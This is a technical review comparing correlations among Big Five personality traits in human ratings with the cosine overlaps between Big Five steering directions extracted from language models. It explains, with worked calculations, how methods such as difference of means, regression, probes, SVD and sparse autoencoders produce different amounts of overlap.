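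Researchers can separate the two by asking several people to rate the same person. Take an invented case in which self-rated agreeableness and self-rated conscientiousness correlate at 0.35. Self-ratings and friends' ratings correlate at 0.40 for each trait, while self-rated agreeableness correlates at 0.08 with friend-rated conscientiousness. If the friend doesn't share the person's halo, the 0.08 is free of it. Correcting for the imperfect agreement between raters gives

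0.08 / √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.20

The two traits would then correlate at 0.20, and the halo would account for most of the difference between that and 0.35. Psychologists call measuring several traits with several methods a multitrait–multimethod design. In 2012, Chang, Connelly and Geeza extended it to meta-analysis in *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*.

In *Towards understanding assessments of the Big Five*, Biesanz and West (2004) compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings from their peers and parents. They found that different raters agreed about each trait, but that ratings of different traits did not correlate across raters. Different traits correlated moderately only when the same person rated them all. They concluded that whether the Big Five are orthogonal depends on the source of the data.

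In *The Nature and Structure of Correlations Among Big Five Ratings*, Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009) fitted a model to four multi-rater datasets with three sources of correlation, the higher-order factors alpha and beta, and halo. Halo was mostly unique to each rater, as one would expect of a rating habit. But raters agreed moderately about a person's alpha and beta, so the higher-order factors did not disappear entirely.

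The choice of questionnaire may explain part of this disagreement. Biesanz and West used single adjectives, and raters tend to agree less about adjectives than about full phrases such as "worries a lot". Lower agreement makes any real correlation between traits harder to detect across raters. In a 2006 multi-rater study, DeYoung found cross-rater correlations consistent with stability and plasticity, and strong evidence that evaluative bias inflates the correlations within one rater's answers.

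Ulrich Schimmack, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, has since become more sceptical. On his blog Replication Index, in *When personality psychologists are high* (2019), he describes including alpha and beta as a compromise after a dispute with DeYoung during peer review. In *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (2020), he reports a slightly negative, near-zero correlation between extraversion and openness, whereas plasticity requires a clearly positive one. These blog analyses are weaker evidence than a published replication, but the weak correlations of openness in the sample of 884 people also fit poorly with a strong plasticity factor.

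### Blended items

Even a correlation that holds across raters doesn't prove that a higher-order factor exists. In the kindness and orderliness example, each item had a small second loading of 0.17. A researcher can describe the data either as pure items measuring two correlated traits or as slightly mixed items measuring two uncorrelated traits. Both descriptions give the same total scores and the same correlation of 0.34.

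Ashton and colleagues argued in *Higher order factors of personality* (2009) that trait scales may correlate because they contain blends of otherwise independent factors, and that only data on narrower characteristics can distinguish this from a higher-order factor. For example, if politeness, one part of agreeableness, also reflects conscientiousness, it would correlate with conscientiousness, but other parts, such as compassion, would not. If a higher-order factor such as stability were the cause, both parts should correlate with conscientiousness in proportion to their loadings on agreeableness. Ashton and colleagues compared the two explanations in three samples, using a questionnaire that divides each trait into two parts, and the blended model fitted better. With another inventory, the six-factor HEXACO, they found sets of items for all six factors that were uncorrelated with one another.

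Blends would also affect ratings by others. If an agreeableness scale contains an item about keeping promises, both the person and a friend will consider the person's conscientiousness when answering it. The agreeableness and conscientiousness scales will then correlate across raters even without a halo. A researcher who fits only a model with a stability factor would miss this. On Replication Index, Schimmack criticises psychology journals for publishing tests of a single preferred model without comparing it with rivals, citing, for example, a 2019 article that linked stability to a biological marker.

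Item wording can also influence scores on several traits at once. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020), in *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, asked experts and lay people which items in common questionnaires describe how competently someone does something. To give an invented example, "I handle difficult guests well" describes competence, while "I invite guests often" describes only behaviour. Both groups could tell such items apart. People's answers to the competence items formed a higher-order factor across the five traits, and a model with only a general factor accounted for these answers better than one that also tied them to the individual traits. Rewording the items could therefore reduce the correlations between traits, even with the same people answering.

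### Evidence that the general factor is real

Defenders of the general factor have tried to show that it predicts things outside the questionnaire. Van der Linden and colleagues found that it was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance, and concluded that it is at least partly real. The supervisors did not fill in the personality questionnaires, so employees' flattering views of themselves are unlikely to be the only explanation for this relationship. But a total score that includes conscientiousness could predict job performance even if no general factor existed, because conscientious people do better work.

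Other researchers propose that the general factor measures social effectiveness, the ability to get along with people and achieve one's goals in social settings. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues tested this in *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*, using 142 datasets with 36,268 people. According to Dunkel and colleagues, the general factor's association with trait emotional intelligence is strong enough to suggest that the two are the same. However, people usually rate their own trait emotional intelligence, so a halo effect would raise those scores along with the personality scores.

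In their own long-term study, Dunkel and colleagues used archival data on 157 people whose resilience observers had rated from childhood to early adulthood. As young adults, the same people completed personality questionnaires, from which the researchers calculated the general factor. The estimated correlation between resilience and the general factor was 0.85. Self-flattery can't easily explain this result, because other people rated the resilience, in many cases years earlier. The sample is small, though, and the 0.85 comes from a statistical model that removes short-term fluctuations, so it is probably higher than the correlation between the raw scores. The result also supports a link between personality and resilience more directly than it supports a single cause behind all five traits.

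Both sides now accept that ordinary questionnaire scores correlate and that a single rater's answers exaggerate the correlations. The evidence for a distinct trait is weakest for the general factor, because halo can produce a very similar pattern and the ten correlations can't distinguish a general factor from two correlated factors. The evidence for stability is stronger because different raters partly agree about it, but items that measure more than one trait could explain that agreement. In 2025, Richardson, Bates and colleagues were still investigating whether the general factor appears because researchers ignore such items (*Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?*).

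## What overlaps have been measured in language models?

Few researchers have published cosines for all ten pairs of Big Five directions. Bhandari and colleagues did, and nine of their ten pairs overlap far more than random directions would. Two other papers describe Big Five vectors as nearly or approximately orthogonal, but one of them also reports overlaps larger than any of those nine.

### Cosines from labelled text

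Bhandari and colleagues used texts from BIG5-CHAT, a public dataset of conversational text labelled high or low on a trait. They report a total of 20,000 texts, but 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts for each of five traits would make 50,000.

After computing a difference of means at each layer, they combined the layers into a single direction for each trait:

d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Here d₁ is the direction at layer 1 and w₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for layers that separate high-trait from low-trait texts well. Each trait has its own weights, so the cosines don't describe any single layer. With two layers and equal weights, for example, the dot product of the extraversion and openness directions averages four comparisons. Two compare the traits at the same layer, and two compare extraversion at one layer with openness at the other.

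These are the cosines they obtained:

| | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **O** | 1 | 0.334 | 0.682 | 0.373 | −0.479 |
| **C** | 0.334 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.334 | −0.411 |
| **E** | 0.682 | 0.036 | 1 | 0.246 | −0.456 |
| **A** | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.246 | 1 | −0.554 |
| **N** | −0.479 | −0.411 | −0.456 | −0.554 | 1 |

Extraversion and openness overlap most, at an angle of 47 degrees. Agreeableness and neuroticism point in partly opposite directions. Conscientiousness and extraversion are almost perpendicular. Theirs is the only cosine small enough to be plausible for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. All four negative cosines involve neuroticism, so reversing that direction to represent emotional stability would make all ten cosines positive. The average absolute cosine is 0.39.

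Sampling noise is unlikely to explain cosines of this size, but features of the dataset might. If the texts labelled high in openness and those labelled high in extraversion both sound enthusiastic, the two directions will partly point towards enthusiasm. Bhandari and colleagues report no cosines from shuffled labels or from a second dataset, either of which would help show how much of the overlap comes from the traits themselves.

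The matrix's caption doesn't give the model or the stage at which they measured the cosines. The stage matters because, before steering, they projected the five directions onto a few principal components and then, as they describe it, made pairs with a cosine above 0.5 orthogonal. The matrix must predate the orthogonalization, because it still contains 0.682 and −0.554. It must also predate any projection onto fewer than five dimensions, because that would make its smallest eigenvalue 0, and it is 0.23.

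### How many dimensions the five directions fill

The five eigenvalues of the matrix are 2.60, 1.07, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.23. One axis holds 52% of the directions' combined squared length, compared with 20% if they were orthogonal. The effective rank is 73% of its maximum when calculated from the eigenvalues and 92% when calculated from the singular values. The eigenvalue calculation would also give 73% if all ten pairs of directions had a cosine of about 0.45.

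The matrix also shows how much of each direction lies outside the space that the other four span. For just two directions with a cosine of 0.682, this share of the squared length would be 1 − 0.682² = 53%. Comparing each trait with all four others gives:

| Trait | Share of squared length outside the other four |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 70% |
| Agreeableness | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 52% |
| Extraversion | 44% |
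| Openness | 43% |

All five shares would be 100% if the directions were orthogonal, and 0% if the directions fit into three dimensions and each was a combination of the other four. Every trait here, even openness, has a substantial part that the other four lack.

This makes it harder to accept Bhandari and colleagues' claim that the directions share a low-dimensional space. The table compares their principal component results for four models with the results expected from the cosine matrix and from five orthogonal directions. Both expected results assume that all directions have equal length.

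| Directions | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 53.1% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 96.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 53.8% | 29.1% | 13.5% | 96.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55.6% | 27.0% | 13.3% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.2% | 26.0% | 17.2% | 93.4% |
| Cosine matrix, centred | 50% | 27% | 16% | 93% |
| Cosine matrix, uncentred | 52% | 21% | 13% | 87% |
| Orthogonal, centred | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
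| Orthogonal, uncentred | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The totals for the four models appear to come from a centred analysis, since they are all higher than the uncentred total for the cosine matrix. Centring leaves four components, so when the first three total 96%, the fourth holds only 4%, compared with 25% for orthogonal directions. This is good evidence of overlap. But because centring removes the average of the five directions, the analysis can't show that the original directions fit into three dimensions. Replacing neuroticism with emotional stability would also lower the matrix's centred total from 93% to about 90%.

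Keeping only three components can also create overlap. Five directions can't all be orthogonal in three dimensions, and the average of their ten squared cosines must be at least 0.17, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.41. If Bhandari and colleagues kept three components for steering, their steering vectors would overlap at least this much even if the original directions had been orthogonal.

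Of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B comes closest to the centred matrix. That is weak evidence about where the matrix came from, because the combined directions may have had different lengths.

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, used the same method on LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B and again found substantial overlap. The paper doesn't include a matrix of the original cosines, but it reports a test on LLaMA-3-8B that took each pair with a cosine above 0.5 and subtracted half of the shared part from one of the two directions. The largest cosine left was 0.527.

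After this procedure is applied once to the earlier matrix, the largest cosine is at most 0.48, whichever direction in each pair is changed. The earlier matrix therefore probably doesn't describe the directions that Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim computed for LLaMA-3-8B. If the 0.527 is from a pair they applied the procedure to once, that pair's original cosine was about 0.78, higher than any in the earlier matrix.

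### Nearly orthogonal vectors in three model families

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about the same five traits. It compares the Big Five, the Myers–Briggs types and an ad hoc collection of traits in three model families. The effective rank was 97–99% for the Big Five and Myers–Briggs vectors and 85% for the ad hoc traits. The paper concludes that independence depends mainly on the framework's design and less on the model.

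Its abstract doesn't specify the models or the formula for effective rank. Depending on the formula, 97% could mean typical cosines of about 0.13 or 0.29. But the two groups found different amounts of overlap, and the formula can't explain the whole difference, because Bhandari and colleagues' matrix falls below 97% with either one.

A framework's design probably affects how much its trait directions overlap, because an ad hoc list may include several traits with similar meanings that a factor analysis would have merged. For example, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares directions for seven traits chosen for studying AI safety. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to have positive cosines with one another, as did those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.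 Cosines between the two groups tended to be negative.

Language models also reproduce many of the relations people perceive between traits. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how 385 pairs of opposite traits, such as empath–psychopath, relate to one another in data from humans and from language models. For each pair, the researchers correlated its relations to all the others in the human data with those in the model data, and the median correlation was 0.8. A list with many related traits should therefore produce related directions, if the directions capture what the trait names mean.

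But comparing 97–99% with 85% may exaggerate the effect of design, because effective rank also depends on the number of traits in the set. If every pair in the set has the same cosine, the following cosines all give an effective rank of 85%, calculated from eigenvalues.

| Number of traits | Cosine between each pair |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.17 |

With five traits, cosines of 0.13 give an effective rank of 97%. If the ad hoc collection had 20 traits, cosines only slightly higher than that would give 85%. A fairer test would draw many random sets of five traits from the ad hoc collection, extract all the directions in the same way and compare each set with the Big Five.

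Choosing traits that were designed to be independent isn't enough to make their directions independent. Bhandari and colleagues used the Big Five and still found an average absolute cosine of 0.39 between the directions. The overlap also seems to depend on the model. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the division of the same traits into two groups was weakest in Qwen and strongest in Gemma.

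### Separate vectors for the high and low poles

*PERSONA*, by Xiachong Feng and colleagues, uses ten vectors instead of five, with one for each end of each trait:

| Trait | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | inventive | consistent |
| Conscientiousness | dependable | careless |
| Extraversion | outgoing | solitary |
| Agreeableness | compassionate | self-interested |
| Neuroticism | nervous | calm |

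Feng and colleagues obtained the vectors from a model's own answers. For each pole, another language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and forty questions. In one pair for "consistent", the first instruction calls for traditional and established methods and the second for innovative and novel ones. They set aside twenty of the questions for testing, and the model answered the other twenty under both kinds of instruction. Each vector is the average activation for answers expressing the trait minus the average for answers suppressing it. Unlike Bhandari and colleagues, Feng and colleagues used one layer. They chose layer 20 after comparing five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they don't name the model in the caption of their cosine figure.

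They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal. Ten vectors form 45 pairs, and five of these pairs are opposite poles, which should have strongly negative cosines. The claim must therefore concern the other 40 pairs. The text gives the cosines for four of them:

| Pair | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 | 41° |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | 136° |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 | 51° |
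| Nervous and careless | 0.601 | 53° |

These overlaps are large. The directions for calm and dependable are closer together than those for extraversion and openness in the matrix from Bhandari and colleagues. Feng and colleagues discuss these four pairs because the overlaps were unexpected, so the pairs are not a representative sample, and most of the other 36 may be much closer to perpendicular. Even so, describing the directions as "approximately orthogonal" is misleading for anyone who wants to steer calmness or carelessness.

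The ten vectors are hard to compare directly with five two-ended directions, but the published cosines are enough for an estimate of one pair. If every vector has length 1, subtracting careless from dependable gives a conscientiousness direction, and subtracting calm from nervous gives a neuroticism direction. Their dot product is

(dependable · nervous) − 0.751 − 0.601 − 0.714 = (dependable · nervous) − 2.066

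Each of the two differences has a length of at most 2, so the product of their lengths is at most 4. The cosine between conscientiousness and neuroticism is therefore −0.52 or more strongly negative, unless dependable and nervous have a positive cosine, which is unlikely given the other three values. Bhandari and colleagues found −0.411 for this pair, so the two groups agree on the sign. The overlap is probably larger in the other paper, which calls its vectors approximately orthogonal.

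The results differ for other traits. Feng and colleagues describe the inventive vector as minimally correlated with the nervous and careless vectors, but in Bhandari and colleagues' matrix, openness has a cosine of −0.479 with neuroticism and 0.334 with conscientiousness. Feng and colleagues' outgoing and careless vectors overlap strongly, while extraversion and conscientiousness are almost perpendicular in the matrix. These comparisons are less reliable because a vector for one pole may contain something that its opposite lacks. For example, the careless vector could include impulsiveness even if the dependable vector does not include as much caution.

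Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to associations in the model's training text. People often describe calm characters as steady and reliable, and outgoing ones as impulsive. This is plausible, but the cosines alone can't show how much of the overlap comes from training and how much from the instructions. An instruction to be careless might also lead the model to write in an agitated style, and the careless vector would overlap with the nervous vector even if the model otherwise represented the two concepts separately.

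### Other evidence from 2026

In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues expected Big Five vectors to interfere with one another when added together. They compared vectors trained separately for each trait with vectors trained one after another, using a method that accounts for the earlier ones. They report that overlaps between different traits fell sharply with the second method, so the separately trained vectors must have overlapped considerably. A low cosine between trait vectors may therefore result from a training method designed to reduce it, and is not necessarily evidence that the model keeps the traits separate.

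*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) offers a possible reason why openness and extraversion overlap. It places directions for personality traits and emotions in the same semantic space and measures the cosines between them. These directions help show what the traits have in common, although they are not directions for steering a model.

| Emotion | Cosine with extraversion | Cosine with openness |
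|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Joy | 0.40 | 0.27 |

According to the paper, the two traits overlap considerably. This matches the largest cosine in the matrix from Bhandari and colleagues, and suggests that the two directions may share a component of positive emotion. Curiosity, which one might expect to distinguish openness, had a cosine of only 0.02 with it. The agreeableness direction had low cosines with all the emotions, but it also did not significantly predict the trait, so the low cosines could come from a poor estimate of the direction.

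### Disagreements of fact and of wording

The studies with direct measurements of Big Five vectors compare as follows.

| Study | Directions | Overlap | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Difference of means on labelled text, with layers combined; matrix from an unnamed model | Average absolute cosine 0.39, highest 0.682; effective rank 73% (eigenvalues) or 92% (singular values) | Neither orthogonal nor independent |
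| Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim | Same recipe; LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B | At least one cosine above 0.5 in LLaMA-3-8B, perhaps as high as 0.78 | Substantial overlap, but also "slightly coupled" |
| *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* | Trait vectors from three model families | Effective rank 97–99%, formula not given in the abstract | Nearly orthogonal |
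| *PERSONA* | Difference of means on instructed answers, one vector for each pole; probably Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Absolute cosines of 0.60–0.75 for four of 40 pairs | Approximately orthogonal |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Vectors trained separately for each trait | Overlap that fell sharply with sequential training | Not naturally orthogonal |

Much of the apparent conflict between *PERSONA* and Bhandari and colleagues is about wording. Both found that some pairs of directions overlap heavily and others are close to perpendicular. *PERSONA* treats the large overlaps as exceptions to a general rule of orthogonality, partly because the side effects in its steering tests were small and predictable. Bhandari and colleagues treat the overlaps as the main result. Even within one abstract, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim write of both "substantial geometric dependence" and a "slightly coupled subspace".

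An effective rank of 97–99% for the Big Five is incompatible with the cosine matrix from Bhandari and colleagues under either common formula for effective rank, so the two sets of vectors must differ. The results for openness and neuroticism also seem to conflict. Their cosine is −0.479 in the matrix, but *PERSONA* reports minimal correlation between inventive and nervous.

Neither conflict shows that one group made a mistake, because the researchers used different texts or instructions, combined layers differently, and probably used different models. Frising and Balcells also used another estimator, fitting their directions to questionnaire scores with regression. With so many differences, we can't tell from the published cosines whether the models represent personality differently or the researchers extracted different things from them.

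## Why do different extraction methods give different answers?

Texts that differ in extraversion usually differ in other ways too. For example, an outgoing character in a story may also be more curious than a shy one. Some methods for computing an extraversion direction keep these other differences, and some remove them. With the same model and texts, this choice can move the cosine between two trait directions from 0 to almost 0.7.

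### How correlated examples tilt the directions

Suppose a model represents extraversion and openness along two perpendicular axes:

a = sE·uE + sO·uO

Here a is the activation for a text, sE and sO are the text's scores for extraversion and openness, and uE and uO are perpendicular unit vectors. In an example with twenty texts, ten are extraverted (sE = 1) and ten are introverted (sE = −1). Seven of the extraverted texts are high in openness (sO = 1) and three are low (sO = −1). Three of the introverted texts are high in openness and seven are low. The two scores therefore have a correlation of 0.4.

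The extraverted texts have an average openness of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, so their average activation is (1, 0.4). The introverted texts average (−1, −0.4). Subtracting gives an extraversion direction of (2, 0.8), although the model's own extraversion axis is (1, 0). The same calculation for openness gives (0.8, 2). The cosine between them is

(2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 2) / (2² + 0.8²) = 3.2 / 4.64 = 0.69

In general, if both scores have the same variance and correlate at r, difference of means gives uE + r·uO for extraversion and r·uE + uO for openness. Their dot product is 2r and each has a squared length of 1 + r², so

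cosine = 2r / (1 + r²)

Difference of means includes everything that differs between the high and low groups in the trait's direction. If two traits correlate at r = 0.4 in the data, each direction therefore tilts 22 degrees towards the other, which reduces the angle between them from 90 to 46 degrees.

Linear regression finds the direction whose readings best predict the extraversion score. In the example this is uE, because uE·a equals sE exactly. The difference-of-means direction predicts less well because it gives an introverted text a higher reading if the text is high in openness. Using regression to predict the openness score gives uO, so the cosine between the two regression directions is 0.

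Regression separates the traits this cleanly only when the activations contain little other variation. If the reading along uE is noisy, a text's openness helps predict its extraversion, and the regression direction tilts towards uO. The last column of this table assumes that random variation along every axis is as large as the variation due to each trait.

| Score correlation | Difference of means | Regression, no noise | Regression, with noise |
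|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.53 |

As the noise grows, the regression result approaches the difference-of-means result. Ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors to prevent overfitting, also approaches it when the penalty is large.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula assumes that the model represents traits linearly, that the two axes are perpendicular, and that both traits move the activation equally far. If openness moves it twice as far as extraversion, a score correlation of 0.4 gives a cosine of 0.77 instead of 0.69. The formula also assumes that the two traits are mixed to the same degree in both sets of texts. If the score correlation is 0.4 in the extraversion texts but the openness texts don't vary in extraversion, the cosine is only 0.37.

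With five traits, smaller correlations are enough. If the scores for all ten pairs of traits correlate at 0.17, difference of means gives directions with pairwise cosines of about 0.38, even when the model's five axes are perpendicular.

Bhandari and colleagues published a cosine of 0.682 between the extraversion and openness directions. A correlation of 0.39 between the training texts' scores on the two traits would produce that cosine. This is only suggestive, because some correlation could produce any given cosine, and overlapping axes in the model could produce the same one even if the scores were uncorrelated. To tell whether the cosine comes from the texts or the model, a researcher would have to score the training texts on both traits and measure the correlation.

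Regression can also mislead when the model's axes do overlap. Suppose the extraversion axis uE is (1, 0) and the openness axis uO is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. To read extraversion without interference from openness, regression must use a direction perpendicular to uO, which is (0.8, −0.6). For openness, it must use one perpendicular to uE, which is (0, 1). The cosine between these two directions is −0.6, the opposite sign from the cosine between the axes. Regression finds good directions for reading each trait, but these differ from the directions along which the model's activations move when a trait changes.

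One method in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of direction-finding methods for image models, addresses this. It uses a regression formula to estimate the pattern a concept produces in the activations, instead of interpreting a classifier's weights directly.

### Classifier probes

A classifier probe learns to sort activations into groups, such as high and low extraversion, and its weights serve as the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* contrasts logistic regression, a common classifier, with difference of means, which uses only the two group averages. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to classify all the training activations, so it can separate the groups better when the averages represent them poorly.

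A classifier, like regression on scores, gives little weight to differences that don't help predict the label. In the twenty-text example, a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest gap, would return exactly uE. The direction from logistic regression can tilt towards uO if the researcher penalises large weights.

The direction a probe finds depends on its training labels as much as on the classifier. The probes in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) predict which of the five traits a questionnaire item belongs to. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot" both belong to extraversion, so a direction from such a probe represents sociability as a topic and does little to distinguish sociable speakers from unsociable ones. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses activations from prompts that assign the model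 one of three personalities (neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness).

Comparing traits with one another also makes some cosines negative. If a researcher subtracts the average of all five traits' activations from each trait's average, the resulting vectors add up to zero. If they are equally long and equally far apart, every cosine between them must be −0.25, however the model represents the traits.

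### Singular-value decomposition

Singular-value decomposition (SVD), like the closely related principal component analysis, finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using trait scores. In the twenty-text example, the activations vary most along (1, 1), halfway between the two axes, because extraversion and openness usually rise together. A researcher who used this first component as the direction for both traits would get a cosine of 1. The same twenty texts can therefore give a cosine of 0, 0.69 or 1, depending on the extraction method.

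The first principal component may not point towards the trait. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the activations of every high–low pair of texts differ by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers this vector exactly, while the first principal component of the activations can point elsewhere. Noise in the differences can cause a similar problem. If the differences within pairs alternate between (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), but their first principal component is (0, 1).

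Frising and Balcells found both problems in Llama 3.3 70B. At the last token of the prompt, their SVD directions were almost perpendicular to their regression directions, and SVD directions for different traits tended to align with each other. We would expect this if they all followed the largest source of variation in the same set of characters, such as speaking style. The SVD directions also failed to steer the model's answers to a questionnaire-style task. The alignment between SVD directions is therefore poor evidence that the Big Five share an axis.

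### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Each number measures one feature, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for Big Five features in the open model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They had another language model write 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. The sentences in each pair describe the same situation, but one includes a reaction from someone high in the trait and the other a reaction from someone low in it. They kept features that were active in many more sentences at one end of the trait than at the other, and checked whether steering with each feature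 changed the model's answers.

They selected one feature for each trait. When they repeated the analysis with paraphrased sentences, the selected features were active in the following numbers of sentences, out of 500 for each end of the trait (the positive and negative columns).

| Trait | Layer | Positive sentences | Negative sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6 | 208 | 113 |
| Conscientiousness | 7 | 349 | 20 |
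| Extraversion | 13 | 446 | 148 |
| Agreeableness | 9 | 224 | 64 |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 252 | 101 |

The features are active mostly in sentences at one end of a trait, but steering with a positive or negative multiple of a feature could push the model towards either end. A feature that distinguishes the sentences well doesn't always affect the output much. One conscientiousness feature at layer 23 was active in 88.4% of the sentences at one end and 9.6% at the other, but steering with it barely changed the model's answers.

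Choosing a single autoencoder feature excludes much more than taking a difference of means. If extraverted and open texts share an enthusiastic tone, the autoencoder may represent enthusiasm as a separate feature, and choosing one feature per trait then leaves it out of both trait directions. This could make the traits look more independent than they are in ordinary text. The five features also come from five different layers, so a cosine between them would not describe the geometry of any one layer.

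Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, kept more of the difference between high-trait and low-trait text. They used the same model, but first averaged its layer-19 activations for each kind of text and then used a sparse autoencoder to split the difference between the averages into features. Some features raise the trait and others suppress it, and the steering vector combines several of each, with separate weights for the two kinds. Two traits' vectors can overlap if they share features, so the amount of overlap depends partly on how many features the researcher keeps.

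### Instructions in place of labelled texts

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As in *PERSONA*, their method takes activations from the model's own answers under opposing instructions, so it needs no labelled texts. The instructions are system prompts, which apply to a whole conversation.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the method to 240 traits. A language model wrote five pairs of prompts for each trait, and the model under study produced 2,400 answers under each kind of instruction. An automated judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The paper computed vectors only for traits whose prompts produced a large enough difference in score, averaging over all the tokens in the answers. *Neural Transparency* (2025) instead filtered individual answers, keeping answers to positive prompts that scored above 50 and answers to negative prompts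 that scored below 50.

These filters check only the intended trait. One of the negative prompts in *Neural Transparency* tells the model to respond with detachment, focus on facts and dismiss the person's emotions as irrelevant. An answer that follows this prompt is low in empathy but also aloof, which is a sign of introversion. A vector computed from such answers would mix agreeableness with extraversion, as happens with correlated labels, and the filter would not remove the overlap.

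The result also depends on how the model responds to the instructions. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits, including the Big Five, in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The models expressed some traits strongly without any instruction, and other traits were hard to elicit. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" answers, so the method had no examples of that trait to subtract from. If a model is already very agreeable, telling it to be agreeable changes little. Most of the contrast then comes from telling it to be disagreeable, so the vector mainly reflects how the model plays a rude character.

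*PERSONA* tested whether it matters which language model writes the prompts. Vectors based on prompts from smaller open models still steered LLaMA-3-8B well. But this test measured steering performance, and two sets of vectors can steer equally well while having different cosine similarities between trait vectors.

### The regression study by Frising and Balcells

In their December 2025 study, Frising and Balcells also had the model explain each of its 50 questionnaire answers in character. They used these explanations as the descriptions of the 406 characters. They then gave the model each description with ten general questions, such as "Describe a time when you had to make a difficult decision" and "What are the three primary colors?"

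They recorded activations at every layer in three ways: at the last prompt token, averaged over all prompt tokens, and averaged over the answer tokens. At layer 18, directions for different traits had low inner products, which they describe as low cross-talk, and other layers gave similar results. Directions for the same trait showed what they call reasonable alignment across the three methods. They concluded that the trait directions are approximately orthogonal.

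This doesn't necessarily confirm that regression removes the overlap created by correlated data, because they didn't run the regression on individual characters. For each trait, they first averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, then predicted the score from these averages. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow at most 41 different totals, so each regression has at most 41 points in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

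The averaging removes much of the information that regression needs to separate two traits. Suppose extraversion and openness correlate at r, and both scores are measured in standard deviations from their means. Characters with an extraversion score of s then have an average openness of about r·s. With enough characters, the averages would all lie on a line in the direction uE + r·uO. Many weight vectors would then predict the score equally well, and the shortest one, which standard software returns, would point along that line. This is the difference-of-means direction, which gives a cosine of 2r/(1 + r²) between the two traits' directions.

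In practice there are only about ten characters per possible score, so the averages still scatter around the line, and the regression can use some of that scatter to separate the traits. The method therefore falls somewhere between ordinary regression and difference of means. Interpreting the result requires knowing how strongly the 406 characters' trait scores correlate with each other. Low cosines are somewhat surprising if the scores correlate substantially, but almost any supervised method would produce them if the scores barely correlate.

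Noise is another possible explanation. With 41 points and 8,192 dimensions, infinitely many directions fit the scores perfectly, and the chosen one also fits accidental differences between characters. This probably lowers the cosines between traits. Comparing each trait's directions across the three sets of activations gives a partial check on how much. For example, if directions for the same trait had a cosine of 0.6 across the sets and directions for different traits had a cosine of 0.1, correcting for unreliability would raise the cosine between traits only to 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. If the same-trait cosine were 0.2, the corrected value would be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

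"Reasonable alignment" suggests that the directions are not mostly noise, but the check is too lenient because all three sets come from the same characters with the same scores. If the most extraverted characters come from comedies, a comic tone will appear in all three sets and raise their agreement. A split-half check across characters would be stronger. The directions also separate personality adjectives, which is further evidence of a real signal, but a noisy direction can do this too if its noise is perpendicular to the differences between the adjectives.

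The descriptions may also lower the cosines. Each contains explanations for ten items per trait, so the average over the prompt's tokens combines separate passages about sociability, worry, kindness, tidiness and ideas. The extraversion score depends only on the answers to the sociability items. The regression may therefore be detecting which passages changed, and these could be nearly independent even if the model's general representation of an extraverted person includes other traits.

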